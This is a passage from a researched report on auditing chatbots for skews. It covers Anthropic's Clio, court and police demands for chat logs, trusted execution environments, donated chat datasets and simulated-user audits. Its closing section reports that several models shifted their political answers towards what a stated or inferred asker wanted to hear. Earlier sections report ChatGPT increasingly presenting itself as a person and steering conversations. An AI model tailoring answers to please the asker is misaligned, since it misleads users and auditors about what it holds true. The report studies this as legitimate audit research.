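The findings measure what users wanted, or "intents, not outputs", as Tucker-Ray and colleagues put it. For example, nearly 80% of conversations about social and viral trends involved people, and users in Malaysia specified the exact position of objects more often than users in the United States (32% of conversations compared with 28%). If Gemini drew every surgeon as a man when the prompt didn't specify a gender, none of the published figures would show it.

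The study's closest measure of the quality of Gemini's pictures is how often users discarded one and repeated nearly the same request. This happened in 21% of conversations in Cambodia, the highest rate in the published ranking, and in 17% in Indonesia. Gemini may serve Cambodian users worse, or those users may like to see several versions. To distinguish these explanations, Google would need the labeller to assess the pictures as well as the prompts.

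## When does measurement become surveillance, and can technology prevent it?

Redaction, minimum cluster sizes and noise limit what readers of a published result can learn about a user, but not what the developer can learn, because the developer holds the conversations. Anthropic states that the threat model for its pilot doesn't cover its own use of the tool or its handling of user data in general. The Imperial College audit therefore tested for leaks and didn't assess surveillance.

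Surveillance here means using chats to find or watch particular people. Counting how often a chatbot favours one party doesn't require anyone's name, but it does require stored conversations and a labeller that recognises political talk. A developer or government would need the same two things to find users who talk about politics.

### From a political label to a list of accounts

Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic had Claude select conversations about American politics and voting, which is also how a study of political skew would begin. Staff who enforce the company's rules then looked through the clusters. Tamkin and colleagues report that many were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. In response to others, staff ran Clio again, read a limited number of chats and removed some accounts. Most of the election-related activity they removed was general campaigning,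 such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibit.

Anthropic had a good reason to enforce its rules before an election. But the company, or a government with power over it, could use the same steps to find a party's supporters by changing what it was looking for.

Only the enforcement version of Clio identifies accounts, but research findings can also reach the enforcement team. In the pilot with outside researchers, some clusters described people seeking guidance on prohibited activities. Anthropic says its standard practice is to share such findings, in aggregated form, with its Safeguards team, which enforces the rules. The team gets no names this way, but it learns what to look for and could then run the same analysis with the enforcement version to identify accounts.

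Labelling mistakes matter more when the aim is to identify people than when it is to estimate a total. If 0.5% of a million chats are political, a labeller with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% flags 4,500 political chats and 19,900 others, so about four in five flags are wrong. The Rogan–Gladen correction can fix the total, but it can't show which accounts were wrongly flagged. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false positives and say that Anthropic doesn't punish users automatically on the basis of clusters alone.

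Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. These figures cover every method of detection, not just Clio. They can't show how often Anthropic bans someone by mistake, because many people may not appeal.

Anthropic's other safeguards against misuse are limits on staff access, on the data Clio collects and on how long the company keeps it. In 2024 Clio also didn't support analysis by geography, but by 2026 Free Systems could publish figures for American conversations with Claude, which requires sorting chats by country. That use seems harmless, but it shows that a company can relax its own limits.

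### What courts and police can demand

A court can force even a well-meaning company to hand over its logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and other publishers joined the case. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs so they could look for patterns across many private conversations in how it used their work.

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all its output logs from then on (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). OpenAI had objected that users ask it to delete chats and that privacy laws around the world provide for such requests. *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI's own account of the dispute, says that the company later restored users' control over their deleted chats and that the Times initially demanded 1.4 billion conversations.

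By July 2025 the publishers were asking for 120 million chats, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted. In October OpenAI proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. OpenAI has complied.

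In its appeal, OpenAI (2025) argued that, by the publishers' own admission, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million chats, or 200 to 1,200, might show ChatGPT reciting their articles. The judges found that the other chats could matter too, because they might support OpenAI's defence of fair use, a US legal rule that allows some copying without permission.

An auditor looking for a skew would have a similar reason to ask for the whole sample, because measuring prevalence requires counting both the chats that have a property and those that lack it. National Law Review also points out that when a company runs the search itself, the other side can't check whether it found everything. Sharing the whole sample would make an audit more reliable, but it would also expose more people's conversations.

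Wang relied on the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties may use the evidence. Removing details is the weakest of these safeguards, because language models easily identified people from redacted interviews. Stein also distinguished the chats from secretly recorded phone calls, because users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

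In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had hidden and destroyed evidence. OpenAI called the allegations false and accused the Times of invading the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the case, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment, which could settle the main questions without a trial.

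Police and other government agencies ask for far fewer chats, but they usually want to know whose chats they are. The table shows the requests OpenAI received, taken from its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2024 and late 2025 and its *Trust & transparency* page.

| Period | Requests for the content of chats | Requests for other user data | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
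| July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |

Content requests to a service with more than a billion users rose elevenfold in 18 months but still averaged less than one a day. Anthropic received only two such requests in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts. These numbers don't suggest mass surveillance.

In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI's user data, issued in an investigation into websites hosting images of child sexual abuse. Pfefferkorn (2025) notes in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that other warrants may still be secret. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes this one as a reverse search, in which investigators started with prompts and looked for the unknown person who had typed them. The target was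 a suspected administrator of those sites. The method is more worrying than the scale of the case, because a government could also use it to find whoever asked a chatbot about a banned protest.

Developers keep chat logs mainly for reasons other than measurement. OpenAI stores tens of billions of them in the ordinary course of business, and users expect to be able to reopen old chats. Measurement can add an index to these logs. If a developer stored a political label next to each account, a government could demand a list of everyone who had criticised it, and nobody would have to read a chat to produce it. A developer can avoid creating such a list by keeping only the totals and deleting the individual labels.

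### The case for looking at the logs

Leaving the logs unexamined also harms people, as the GPT-4o update showed. Users can't protect themselves from influence they don't notice, such as the steering in the e-book experiment. A developer that refuses to measure such effects on privacy grounds also avoids findings that would embarrass it.

Monitoring individual accounts can also prevent serious harm. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for suspected child exploitation. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to the same organisation in the second half of 2025. In June 2026, OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably based in China, that had used ChatGPT to write social media posts for a covert political campaign in the United States. The campaign achieved "basically nothing", according to the headline of PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy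 Chinese operation* (2026), so the ban is weaker evidence that monitoring prevents harm than the child protection figures are.

These are good reasons for some monitoring, but they don't justify giving every measurement system access to identities. A developer has to know which account to report when it reports an abuser, but it needs only a count to measure a skew.

Detecting misuse and measuring skew can also require different tools. Anthropic detects abuse images partly by hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file with those of known images. This doesn't require a record of anyone's politics. Detecting influence campaigns is harder to separate from measuring skew, because it may require the same clustering across accounts. Even then, a developer could run the two systems on separate data with separate staff, and use technical controls to ensure that the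 measuring system releases only totals.

### Adding up numbers that nobody can see

An older technique called secure aggregation lets a server learn a total without learning any of the numbers in it. Suppose Marta, Ben and Chloe each asked a chatbot about laptops. Each person's phone stores a 1 if the chatbot recommended the Birch and a 0 if it didn't. Marta's phone has a 1, Ben's a 0 and Chloe's a 1.

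Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds and the other subtracts. Say the numbers are 512 for Marta and Ben, 87 for Marta and Chloe, and 340 for Ben and Chloe:

- Marta's phone sends 1 + 512 + 87 = 600.
- Ben's phone sends 0 − 512 + 340 = −172.
- Chloe's phone sends 1 − 87 − 340 = −426.

The server adds these up and gets 2, the correct number of Birch recommendations, because the secret numbers cancel out. Real systems choose the secret numbers so that each message looks completely random.

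Because the total is exact, an attacker who controlled the other two phones could still find Marta's number by subtraction. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) notes that some systems therefore have each phone add a little noise. It also notes that a phone that has to read and label the text itself must use a small model, which may be less accurate and can slow the device down.

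### How Google counts inside a sealed processor

Google's alternative, which it calls "provably private insights", moves the labelling to its servers but runs it in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor. The processor encrypts the environment's memory, which is meant to prevent the operator from reading the data, and can produce signed evidence of exactly which program is running there. Outsiders can check this evidence from another machine, a process called remote attestation.

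*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Recorder, an app for Google's Pixel phones that records and transcribes speech, uses the system. Suppose Marta has turned on the setting "Improve for everyone" and records a meeting with her accountant. Her phone may then select the transcript for analysis.

Before uploading the transcript, the phone checks a public, tamper-resistant log for two entries. One identifies the software that will manage the decryption keys. The other is an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the transcript and the privacy settings they must use. Because every phone requires a public entry, Google can't secretly give Marta's phone a different policy. The phone then encrypts the transcript, attaches the policy and uploads the file to Google, which stores it but can't open it.

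The key manager runs in its own trusted execution environment. When a program requests the key to Marta's transcript, the key manager checks the signed evidence and releases the key only if her policy lists the program. Anyone can rebuild these programs from their published source code and check that they match the log.

Inside the sealed environment, a small Gemma model reads the transcript and answers a question, such as what kind of recording it is. The software resets the model after each upload so nothing carries over to the next. Another program adds up the answers and applies differential privacy, and only the noisy totals leave the environment.

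The system also records how often each upload has contributed to a result, because Google could otherwise repeat a count many times and average out the noise. If Google restarted the key manager to erase this record, it would also destroy the keys.

The published example sorts Recorder transcripts by topic at ε = 1. Lagzdin and Ramage say this protects everything from one user, whereas Cheu and colleagues say the system treats each upload as a separate unit. Both are true only if each phone contributes one upload. If Marta contributed ten, her combined ε could be as high as 10, and her recordings could make a result up to 22,000 times as likely as it would be without them. Google plans to let analysts set the unit in the access policy, for example as everything from one user in one week.

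The most promising feature for detecting skews is that a labeller in the sealed environment could assess the summaries that Recorder's own AI writes, so a developer could check a product's answers without seeing them. Google describes this feature but gives no results for it. The labeller would need to be good, and the one in use has only 4 billion parameters. In 2025 Google was adding graphics processors with similar protections so that it could run models with more than 20 billion parameters.

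### What the hardware leaves open

Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, which are clues an operator can observe from outside the sealed environment. These include the length of an encrypted file, the time a program takes and its pattern of memory use. If long transcripts took longer to label, the timing would reveal something about each recording. Lagzdin and Ramage also qualify their claims, citing "known weaknesses" in current hardware. The danger is greater when the operator keeps the machines in its own buildings, because it can tamper with them physically.

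Users also have to trust the chip maker, whose technology is used to verify the sealed environment. Google's design assumes that this company is independent and doesn't collude with the operator. That assumption is reasonable when the main safeguard needed is against cheating by the chip maker, which would lose customers if it cheated, but it is less safe against a government that can give both companies secret orders.

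Deletion also relies on trust. The key manager erases each key after a set time, but it takes the time from a clock that Google controls. If Google set the clock back, new keys would appear to phones to have already expired, and the phones would stop uploading. This gives Google an incentive to keep the clock accurate. But an operator that already had the recordings it wanted might not care about losing new ones.

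Even if the hardware works perfectly, there is still a policy question about what Google may ask the labeller. The access policy fixes the program that adds the noise, the value of ε and the number of times Google may use each upload, but Google can change the question put to the labeller whenever it likes. Lagzdin and Ramage argue that this is safe because the noise would hide the answer even if someone wrote a question to single out one user.

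That protects individuals but not groups. An operator could replace "What is this recording about?" with "Does the speaker support the opposition?", and Marta's phone would still accept it. The operator wouldn't learn her answer, but it could track support for the opposition from week to week. If the access policy included the question, outsiders could see it and phones could reject it. This should be feasible, since the policy already covers other settings, but analysts could no longer change their questions freely.

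The most serious limit for chatbots is that the developer usually has the conversation already. A Recorder transcript starts on the phone, so encrypting it before upload prevents Google from reading it. A chatbot's developer receives each message to answer it, and usually stores it in readable form so the user can return to it. Analysing an encrypted copy in a sealed environment would still leave the original accessible to staff, courts and police.

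To close this gap, a developer would have to run the chatbot itself in a trusted execution environment and encrypt the stored history with keys the developer doesn't hold. Cheu and colleagues cite systems from Apple and Meta that already run language models on sensitive data in such environments, though the systems differ in how much outsiders can inspect. But this design would also make it harder for the developer to catch abusers.

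### Rules on purpose, retention and consent

Until developers build chatbots that way, users depend mostly on rules, some of which limit why a company may use or disclose chats. In the pilot, for example, Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed each study before it ran. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) allows disclosure to governments only in response to valid legal process consistent with international human rights norms, or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or physical safety. In civil cases, OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before it discloses anything, if the law allows and it considers this appropriate. Such rules guide staff, but the company can rewrite them. Google's access policy is harder to evade because the hardware enforces it and any change appears in a public log.

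Deleting chats is the stronger protection, since nobody can misuse or demand a conversation that no longer exists. The sample in the New York Times case covered December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), so some of the chats were almost three years old when Wang ordered OpenAI to produce them. With a shorter retention period, OpenAI would already have deleted many of them, but later chats would still have been kept because Wang's preservation order overrode deletion while it was in force.

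Deletion also removes the old conversations that a developer needs for comparing models. As a compromise, the developer could label chats as they arrive, keep only noisy monthly totals and delete the text within weeks. It could then track any skew it had chosen to measure, but it couldn't use last year's chats to answer new questions. Keeping a small sample of chats from users who agree to longer storage would help, though the sample would have some selection bias.

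Consent protects users only to the extent that they understand what they are agreeing to. METR's study of coding used results drawn from the data of Claude Code users who had let Anthropic use it to improve its models. Those users may not have expected their permission to cover research by another organisation, even though METR saw only totals. Google's Recorder study also used data only from people who had opted in, but Google could show them a public list of the programs that would process their data.

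Agreeing to share data with a company can weaken a user's position in court. Stein, for example, cited users' voluntary disclosure as a reason to allow the newspapers' request. The 20 million conversations came from ordinary ChatGPT users, not from OpenAI's business, education or API customers.

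## What can donated chats show?

When users donate their chat histories to researchers, the developer has no say in which questions the researchers ask or what they publish. The chats also contain the answers users received, including any effects of ChatGPT's memory and standing instructions, which tests of the model without them miss.

### How a donation works

Article 15 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) used this right to build InVivoGPT, a collection of chat histories from 300 people. Half lived in the United States, where users can also export their chats from ChatGPT.

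Suppose Marta joins such a study through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. She reads about the risks, gives her consent and asks OpenAI for her data. The archive includes her conversations, the time of each message and the name of the model that produced each answer. She uploads the conversations but not the file with her name, email address and phone number. She then fills in a survey about her age, gender, country and use of chatbots. InVivoGPT paid $5 for the conversations, $2 for the survey and up to $5 for optional extras, such as the donor's ratings of answers.

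The conversations also contain names and addresses. *How People Use ChatGPT*, the 2026 study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, used a script on each donor's device to remove names and contact details before the upload. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied Character.AI, where users talk to chatbots with invented personalities. The study's browser extension let donors review their chats and black out passages before sending anything.

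Labelling the chats can then expose them to another company. Karnam and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o because OpenAI already had the conversations. Zhang and colleagues ran a Llama model on their own server to summarise each chat, and sent only the summaries to GPT-4o.

An export can also show what ChatGPT has stored about a user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined these memory entries in the four-country donations and found that ChatGPT had saved over 95% of them without an explicit request. An auditor who wants to know why two people got different answers could therefore compare their stored profiles as well as their questions.

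### Donations and public collections

The main alternative is a public collection such as WildChat, whose creators offered people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their chats. Karnam and colleagues compared WildChat with InVivoGPT. Most people used WildChat only once, so the researchers also drew a random sample of 300 from the 837 WildChat users who met InVivoGPT's entry requirements of at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

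| | InVivoGPT | Frequent WildChat users (sample) | Everyone on WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 300 | 300 | 2.6 million |
| Conversations | 138,000 | 125,000 | 4.7 million |
| Average exchanges per conversation | 6.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Average days of activity per person | 714 | 333 | 2 |

InVivoGPT has longer conversations and histories than WildChat, which makes it better for finding skews that develop slowly, such as a chatbot becoming more flattering the longer someone uses it. WildChat users also knew that others would see their chats, so they may have avoided private subjects. And because WildChat reached OpenAI's models through the API, ChatGPT's memory did not influence its answers.

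WildChat is useful because anyone can check a finding against the original chats, and researchers can try out questions on it before studying private logs. An older collection, ShareGPT, is less useful for measuring skews because users picked which conversations to share, and people tend to share striking answers.

Donations can also cover several companies' chatbots at once, which allows comparisons that no developer could make from its own logs. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) gathered 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek to study when chatbots search the web.

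### Skews in the answers

InVivoGPT provides the clearest evidence that a chatbot's answers changed. GPT-4o labelled each reply for signs that ChatGPT was presenting itself as a person. The share of replies with such signs rose from about 30% in mid-2024 to about 60% by late 2025. Users treated ChatGPT as a person in 20% to 30% of their messages throughout, so they don't seem to have caused the rise. A change in topics probably didn't cause it either, because the rates were similar across topics.

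This is a skew relative to earlier versions of ChatGPT, though the label covers some very mild behaviour. Two thirds of the flagged replies contained claims to personhood, which include simply using the word "I", and 37% contained expressions of feeling, such as "I am glad".

Karnam and colleagues also report that ChatGPT increasingly steered conversations. Users followed at least one of its suggestions in 11% of conversations before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and in almost 50% afterwards. But the labeller also counted cases in which ChatGPT asked for information and the user supplied it. If Marta asked for a laptop and then answered a question about her budget, the labeller would count that as steering. Longer conversations also offer more chances to follow at least one suggestion. The study didn't examine where the suggestions led, so it can't show whether ChatGPT steered people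 towards a particular product or opinion.

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared how three chatbots respond to vulnerable users. They started with 553 donated transcripts from Character.AI and Replika, an AI companion app, and kept 145 after removing short chats and role play unconnected to the user's own life. They added 386 transcripts from a controlled study in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks.

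A labeller sorted the users' messages into five types, such as distress or a request for help, and the replies into seven, such as advice or a follow-up question. The researchers then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply to each type of message. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's apparent goals from its behaviour. Overall, the technique's predictions were about as accurate as those from simple counts.

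When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 gave practical advice more often than Character.AI (by 25 percentage points) or Replika (by 30). Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. These differences may partly reflect the users, because the Character.AI and Replika donors had sought out a companion and chosen which chats to share, whereas the GPT-4.1 users had joined an experiment. Chu and colleagues therefore treat the results as differences between datasets, not as properties of the chatbots alone.

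Their most striking result comes from the four-week experiment rather than from donated chats. When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 became less likely to ask follow-up questions, by about 8 percentage points a week, and increasingly set boundaries or referred people elsewhere. The mix of users' messages stayed much the same from week to week, so a change in the users is a less likely explanation.

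Other donation studies mainly measure what users do. *How People Use ChatGPT* covers 202,590 conversations from 1,252 donors. For 449 of these donors, it compared their first three active months with their last three and found that the share of conversations in which they expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points. New users with different habits can't explain this rise, because the comparison follows the same people. But users may have learned to confide in ChatGPT, or newer models may have encouraged them to, and the study couldn't separate these explanations. The labeller was also right about only 35% of the conversations it classified as expressive, so the study probably overestimates how common such conversations are overall.

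In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) analysed 84,000 conversations about money and health from a paid panel of Americans to see which kinds of answer led users to repeat their requests. An auditor could also treat repeated requests as a sign of difficulty, and test whether people who write in a certain dialect have to repeat themselves more often.

### Who donates

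All these results depend on who was willing to donate. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, then offered each of them another $20 for their chats. Only 237 accepted. Donors had used the service for longer than non-donors, confided in chatbots more and reported lower well-being. Single users had about 49% higher odds of donating, after accounting for the other traits measured.

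It is unclear whether heavy users were more or less likely to donate their chats. The paper states that they were more likely, but the regression it cites shows the opposite.

Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 30% of its chats with people who confide in it and 10% of its chats with everyone else. If the two groups are the same size and chat equally often, the true rate is 20%. If people who confide are twice as likely to donate, they make up two thirds of donors, and the donated chats show a rate of 23%. Researchers can correct this by weighting each group by its share of all users, as long as the survey asked about confiding. Weighting won't help if people withhold their chats because the flattery embarrasses them, since the survey wouldn't reveal that reason.

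Donors don't always differ so much from other users. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that ChatGPT users who agreed to a follow-up donation had a median of 0.252 conversations a day, compared with 0.259 for those who didn't. But the comparison covered only an already selected group of established users, and people who use ChatGPT about equally often may still get different answers.

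At the other extreme, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) recruited people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, and obtained usable logs from 19. Such a sample can show in detail how a conversation goes wrong, but not how often this happens.

Recruitment narrows the sample before anyone decides whether to donate. The four-country study found its donors through Clickworker, a website for small paid tasks, and two thirds of them were men. InVivoGPT accepted only people with at least 100 conversations, so it leaves out anyone who tried ChatGPT a few times and gave up. If people in some group stopped using a chatbot because it served them badly, the problem would probably not show up in these donations.

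### What a Heckman model can correct

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for unmeasured differences between donors and non-donors with a Heckman selection model, a method from economics. It uses two equations, one for whether a person donates and one for the outcome of interest:

The person donates if a + b·z + u > 0

Outcome = c + d·x + e

Here z and x are measured traits, such as age, and a, b, c and d are numbers that the model estimates. The terms u and e stand for everything unmeasured that affects donation and the outcome. If u and e are correlated, donors differ from non-donors in ways that weighting by measured traits can't fix. Among donors, the average outcome is then:

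c + d·x + ρσ·λ(a + b·z)

In this formula, ρ is the correlation between u and e, σ is the standard deviation of e, and λ is the normal distribution's density divided by its cumulative probability. The value of λ is largest for donors whose measured traits made them unlikely to donate, because they must have had strong unmeasured reasons for donating. If the outcome is flattery, and these donors received more of it than their traits predict, this suggests that the unmeasured reasons for donating go together with flattery. The model uses that link to estimate how far the non-donors differ.

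The method assumes that u and e jointly follow a normal distribution. To be reliable, it also needs at least one trait that affects donation but has no direct effect on the outcome. Without one, the correction term depends only on traits already in the outcome equation, and the model can separate its effect from theirs only through the exact curve of λ.

To correct for who donated, Zhang and colleagues predicted donation from gender, age, relationship status and length of use, but their main model of well-being includes all four. The prediction leaves out how much people confided in chatbots, although this was among the strongest predictors of donating. The corrected results therefore depend heavily on an assumption about how unmeasured differences are distributed, which nobody can check without the missing chats.

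A future study could avoid this problem by randomly offering some people $10 and others $30. The amount would affect who donates, but not what the chatbot had already said to them. Even then, the model would correct only for differences between donors and the other people surveyed, not for users who never saw the survey or chats that donors held back. Donors in the Character.AI study chose which conversations to share, and ChatGPT users can delete chats before exporting the rest.

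### Why 15,000 exchanges can count as 2,540

Conversations from the same donor tend to resemble each other, because people return to the same subjects and the chatbot adapts to them. Each additional exchange from one person therefore adds less information than an exchange with someone new. Suppose 300 donors each provide 50 relevant exchanges, and the within-donor correlation is 0.1. This correlation would be 0 if exchanges from the same person were no more alike than those from different people, and 1 if they were identical. The number of independent exchanges that would carry the same information is:

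(300 × 50) / (1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1) = 15,000 / 5.9 ≈ 2,540

With 15,000 independent exchanges, the smallest lean an auditor could detect is a chatbot favouring one of two options 51.1% of the time. With the equivalent of 2,540 independent exchanges, the smallest detectable lean is 52.8%. Collecting more exchanges from the same 300 donors hardly helps, because they can never provide more information than 3,000 independent exchanges (300 / 0.1). Detecting a 51% lean would take about 2,300 donors with 50 exchanges each.

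The exchanges must also be relevant. If one conversation in a thousand touches on the subject, InVivoGPT contains about 138 such conversations. Even if each came from a different person, that would be enough to detect only a lean of 62% or more.

The problem is worse when a few donors contribute most of the data. The Replika transcripts that Chu and colleagues used contain 26,492 messages and replies, but half of the 47 transcripts have 30 or fewer each. A few very long transcripts supply most of the total, so an average over all the replies would mainly describe how Replika talked to a few people.

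*How People Use ChatGPT* deals with clustering by resampling whole users. Software draws a new set of users at random from the original ones, keeps all of each user's conversations, and recalculates the result. After 5,000 repetitions, the range containing the middle 95% of results shows how much the finding depends on which people happened to donate.

In Pakistan, for example, coursework made up 33% of women's conversations and 21% of men's, but the range for this gap included zero because only 50 of the donors there were women. The range for a smaller gap in India, 26% to 18%, excluded zero. Across the whole study, 21 differences between demographic groups had ranges that excluded zero, but only four still did after a correction for the number of comparisons. An analysis that treated all 202,590 conversations as independent would probably have reported many more differences.

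### What donors give away

The subjects and style of a chat history can still reveal personal details after names are removed. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested this on 1,057 of the donors from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They removed messages in which donors stated facts such as their age, gender, religion or ethnicity, then used a Llama model to predict each donor's age group, gender and country from the remaining messages.

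The table gives F1 scores, which combine how often the model's guesses are right with how many members of each group it finds. A perfect score is 1. The baseline is the score for always guessing the largest group.

| Trait | Baseline | Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.51 |

Some of this is unsurprising, since a person who writes in Portuguese is probably Brazilian if the group has four nationalities. But for gender and country, the model typically needed only the first 5% of a person's messages. In a smaller group of 212 Indian donors, it also guessed education well (0.78) and voting preference less well (0.52).

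Millions of people share a donor's country, gender and age group, but combining these with the rest of the chat history could identify the donor. Models with web search combined details this way to identify people from Anthropic's redacted interviews. Zaman and Garimella's labeller found personal information in 34.5% of the donors' 1.24 million messages. Zaman and Hoque found personal health data in 21% of conversations.

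The model's mistakes matter for audits as well as privacy. It misclassified half of the women as men, often because they asked about technical subjects, and placed none of the 59 donors aged 45 or over in the correct age group. An auditor who used such guesses to compare answers to women and men would put many female programmers in the wrong group and could miss a skew that affected them. Donation studies can avoid this by asking donors about themselves in the survey.

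Researchers limit the privacy risk mainly by restricting access. Karnam and colleagues do not share the chats and plan to delete them within three years of the project's end. This protects donors but prevents other researchers from checking the labels or asking new questions. The four-country team instead plans to let academic researchers apply for controlled access to conversations with identifying details removed.

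None of these measures gives a choice to the other people who appear in the chats. In InVivoGPT, information about family and friends was the second most common type of personal data, after locations. If Marta asked ChatGPT how to support an employee with depression, she could consent to sharing her own words, but she couldn't consent for the employee. Deleting the employee's name would offer little protection if Nowak's Buns employed only one person. Asking everyone mentioned for permission would be impractical, and could reveal to them what the donor had said.

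Running the labeller on the donor's device would protect privacy better, because the researchers would receive only the labels. But this requires a small model, which might make more mistakes, and nobody could check its labels against the text.

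## What can simulated users show?

An auditor can avoid handling private chats by simulating users. The auditor writes two profiles that differ in one trait, sends the same requests repeatedly under each because answers vary by chance, and compares the answers.

Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot recommends the Birch laptop more often to women than to men. The auditor writes 400 requests for a laptop recommendation, with different budgets and needs, and sends each one twice in new conversations, changing only the gender stated in the user's profile. The table shows the counts for the 400 pairs of answers.

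| | Man gets the Birch | Man gets the Alder |
|---|---|---|
| **Woman gets the Birch** | 180 | 50 |
| **Woman gets the Alder** | 30 | 140 |

The chatbot recommended the Birch to the woman 230 times (57.5%) and to the man 210 times (52.5%). In 320 pairs, both got the same advice. In the other 80, the chatbot recommended the Birch only to the woman 50 times and only to the man 30 times. If gender had no effect, either outcome would be equally likely in each of those 80 pairs, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. If the auditor had instead sent 400 requests as women and 400 unrelated ones as men, a gap of at least five points would occur by chance about 16% of the time, because differences in budgets and needs would add to the variation.

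The test also identifies the cause. Only the stated gender differs within each pair, so if chance didn't produce the gap, gender did. In logs and donated chats, women and men may also ask for different things, write differently and have different histories with the chatbot. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, express the effect of a trait as:

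Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Y is the outcome, such as a recommendation for the Birch, and E is its average. The two values of the trait are s₁ and s₀, and π is how the user behaves. Real women and men usually differ in π as well as s, so comparing them mixes the effect of behavior with the effect of the trait.

OpenAI's test of names also held π fixed, but it needed 1.1 million real messages. An auditor can avoid exposing anyone's conversations by writing the messages instead.

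### How the asker's politics change the answers

Many studies have found that language models lean left, typically by giving a model a political questionnaire and scoring its answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested whether the score depends on who seems to be asking.

They used three questionnaires:

- the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz
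- 25 questions from a quiz by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, that sorts people into political types
- 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys, with records of how Democrats and Republicans had answered them.

In April 2026 they gave the three questionnaires to six models from five developers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the models had no information about the asker, all six leaned left on all three. On the survey questions, each model's answers were closer to the Democrats' than to the Republicans' 57% to 63% of the time.

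The researchers then repeated the two quizzes and the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties, adding a sentence about the asker before each question. One version was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another began "As a progressive Democrat" instead. The other three introduced the asker as an academic auditor, a researcher from a progressive think tank, or a researcher from a conservative one. The two stages produced 30,990 responses, of which the researchers excluded about 6% because they couldn't extract an answer.

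| Stated identity of the asker | Share of the 500 questions on which the model was closer to Democrats (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Every model that leaned left by default leaned right when a conservative asked. The academic auditor's introduction changed each model's share by no more than five percentage points. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six models crossed to the right of centre for the conservative, while GPT-4o moved only about halfway to the centre.

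The conservative label had a much larger effect than the progressive one. Törnberg and Schimmel put the ratio at about eight to one, measured by how far each model's answers moved towards those of the asker's party. The exact ratio is unreliable because the progressive label had no average effect when they collected four answers to each question instead of one. Models that already side with Democrats on three quarters of the questions also have less room to move left than right.

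Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models infer who is asking even when they aren't told. When asked to describe the person behind an unlabelled question, the models named a researcher, pollster or similar figure 94% of the time. They also answered that this person wanted to hear the Democrats' preferred answer in 75% of cases, compared with 87% for a stated progressive and 19% for a stated conservative. On this view, the usual left-leaning score comes partly from the models tailoring their answers to what an imagined academic wants to hear.

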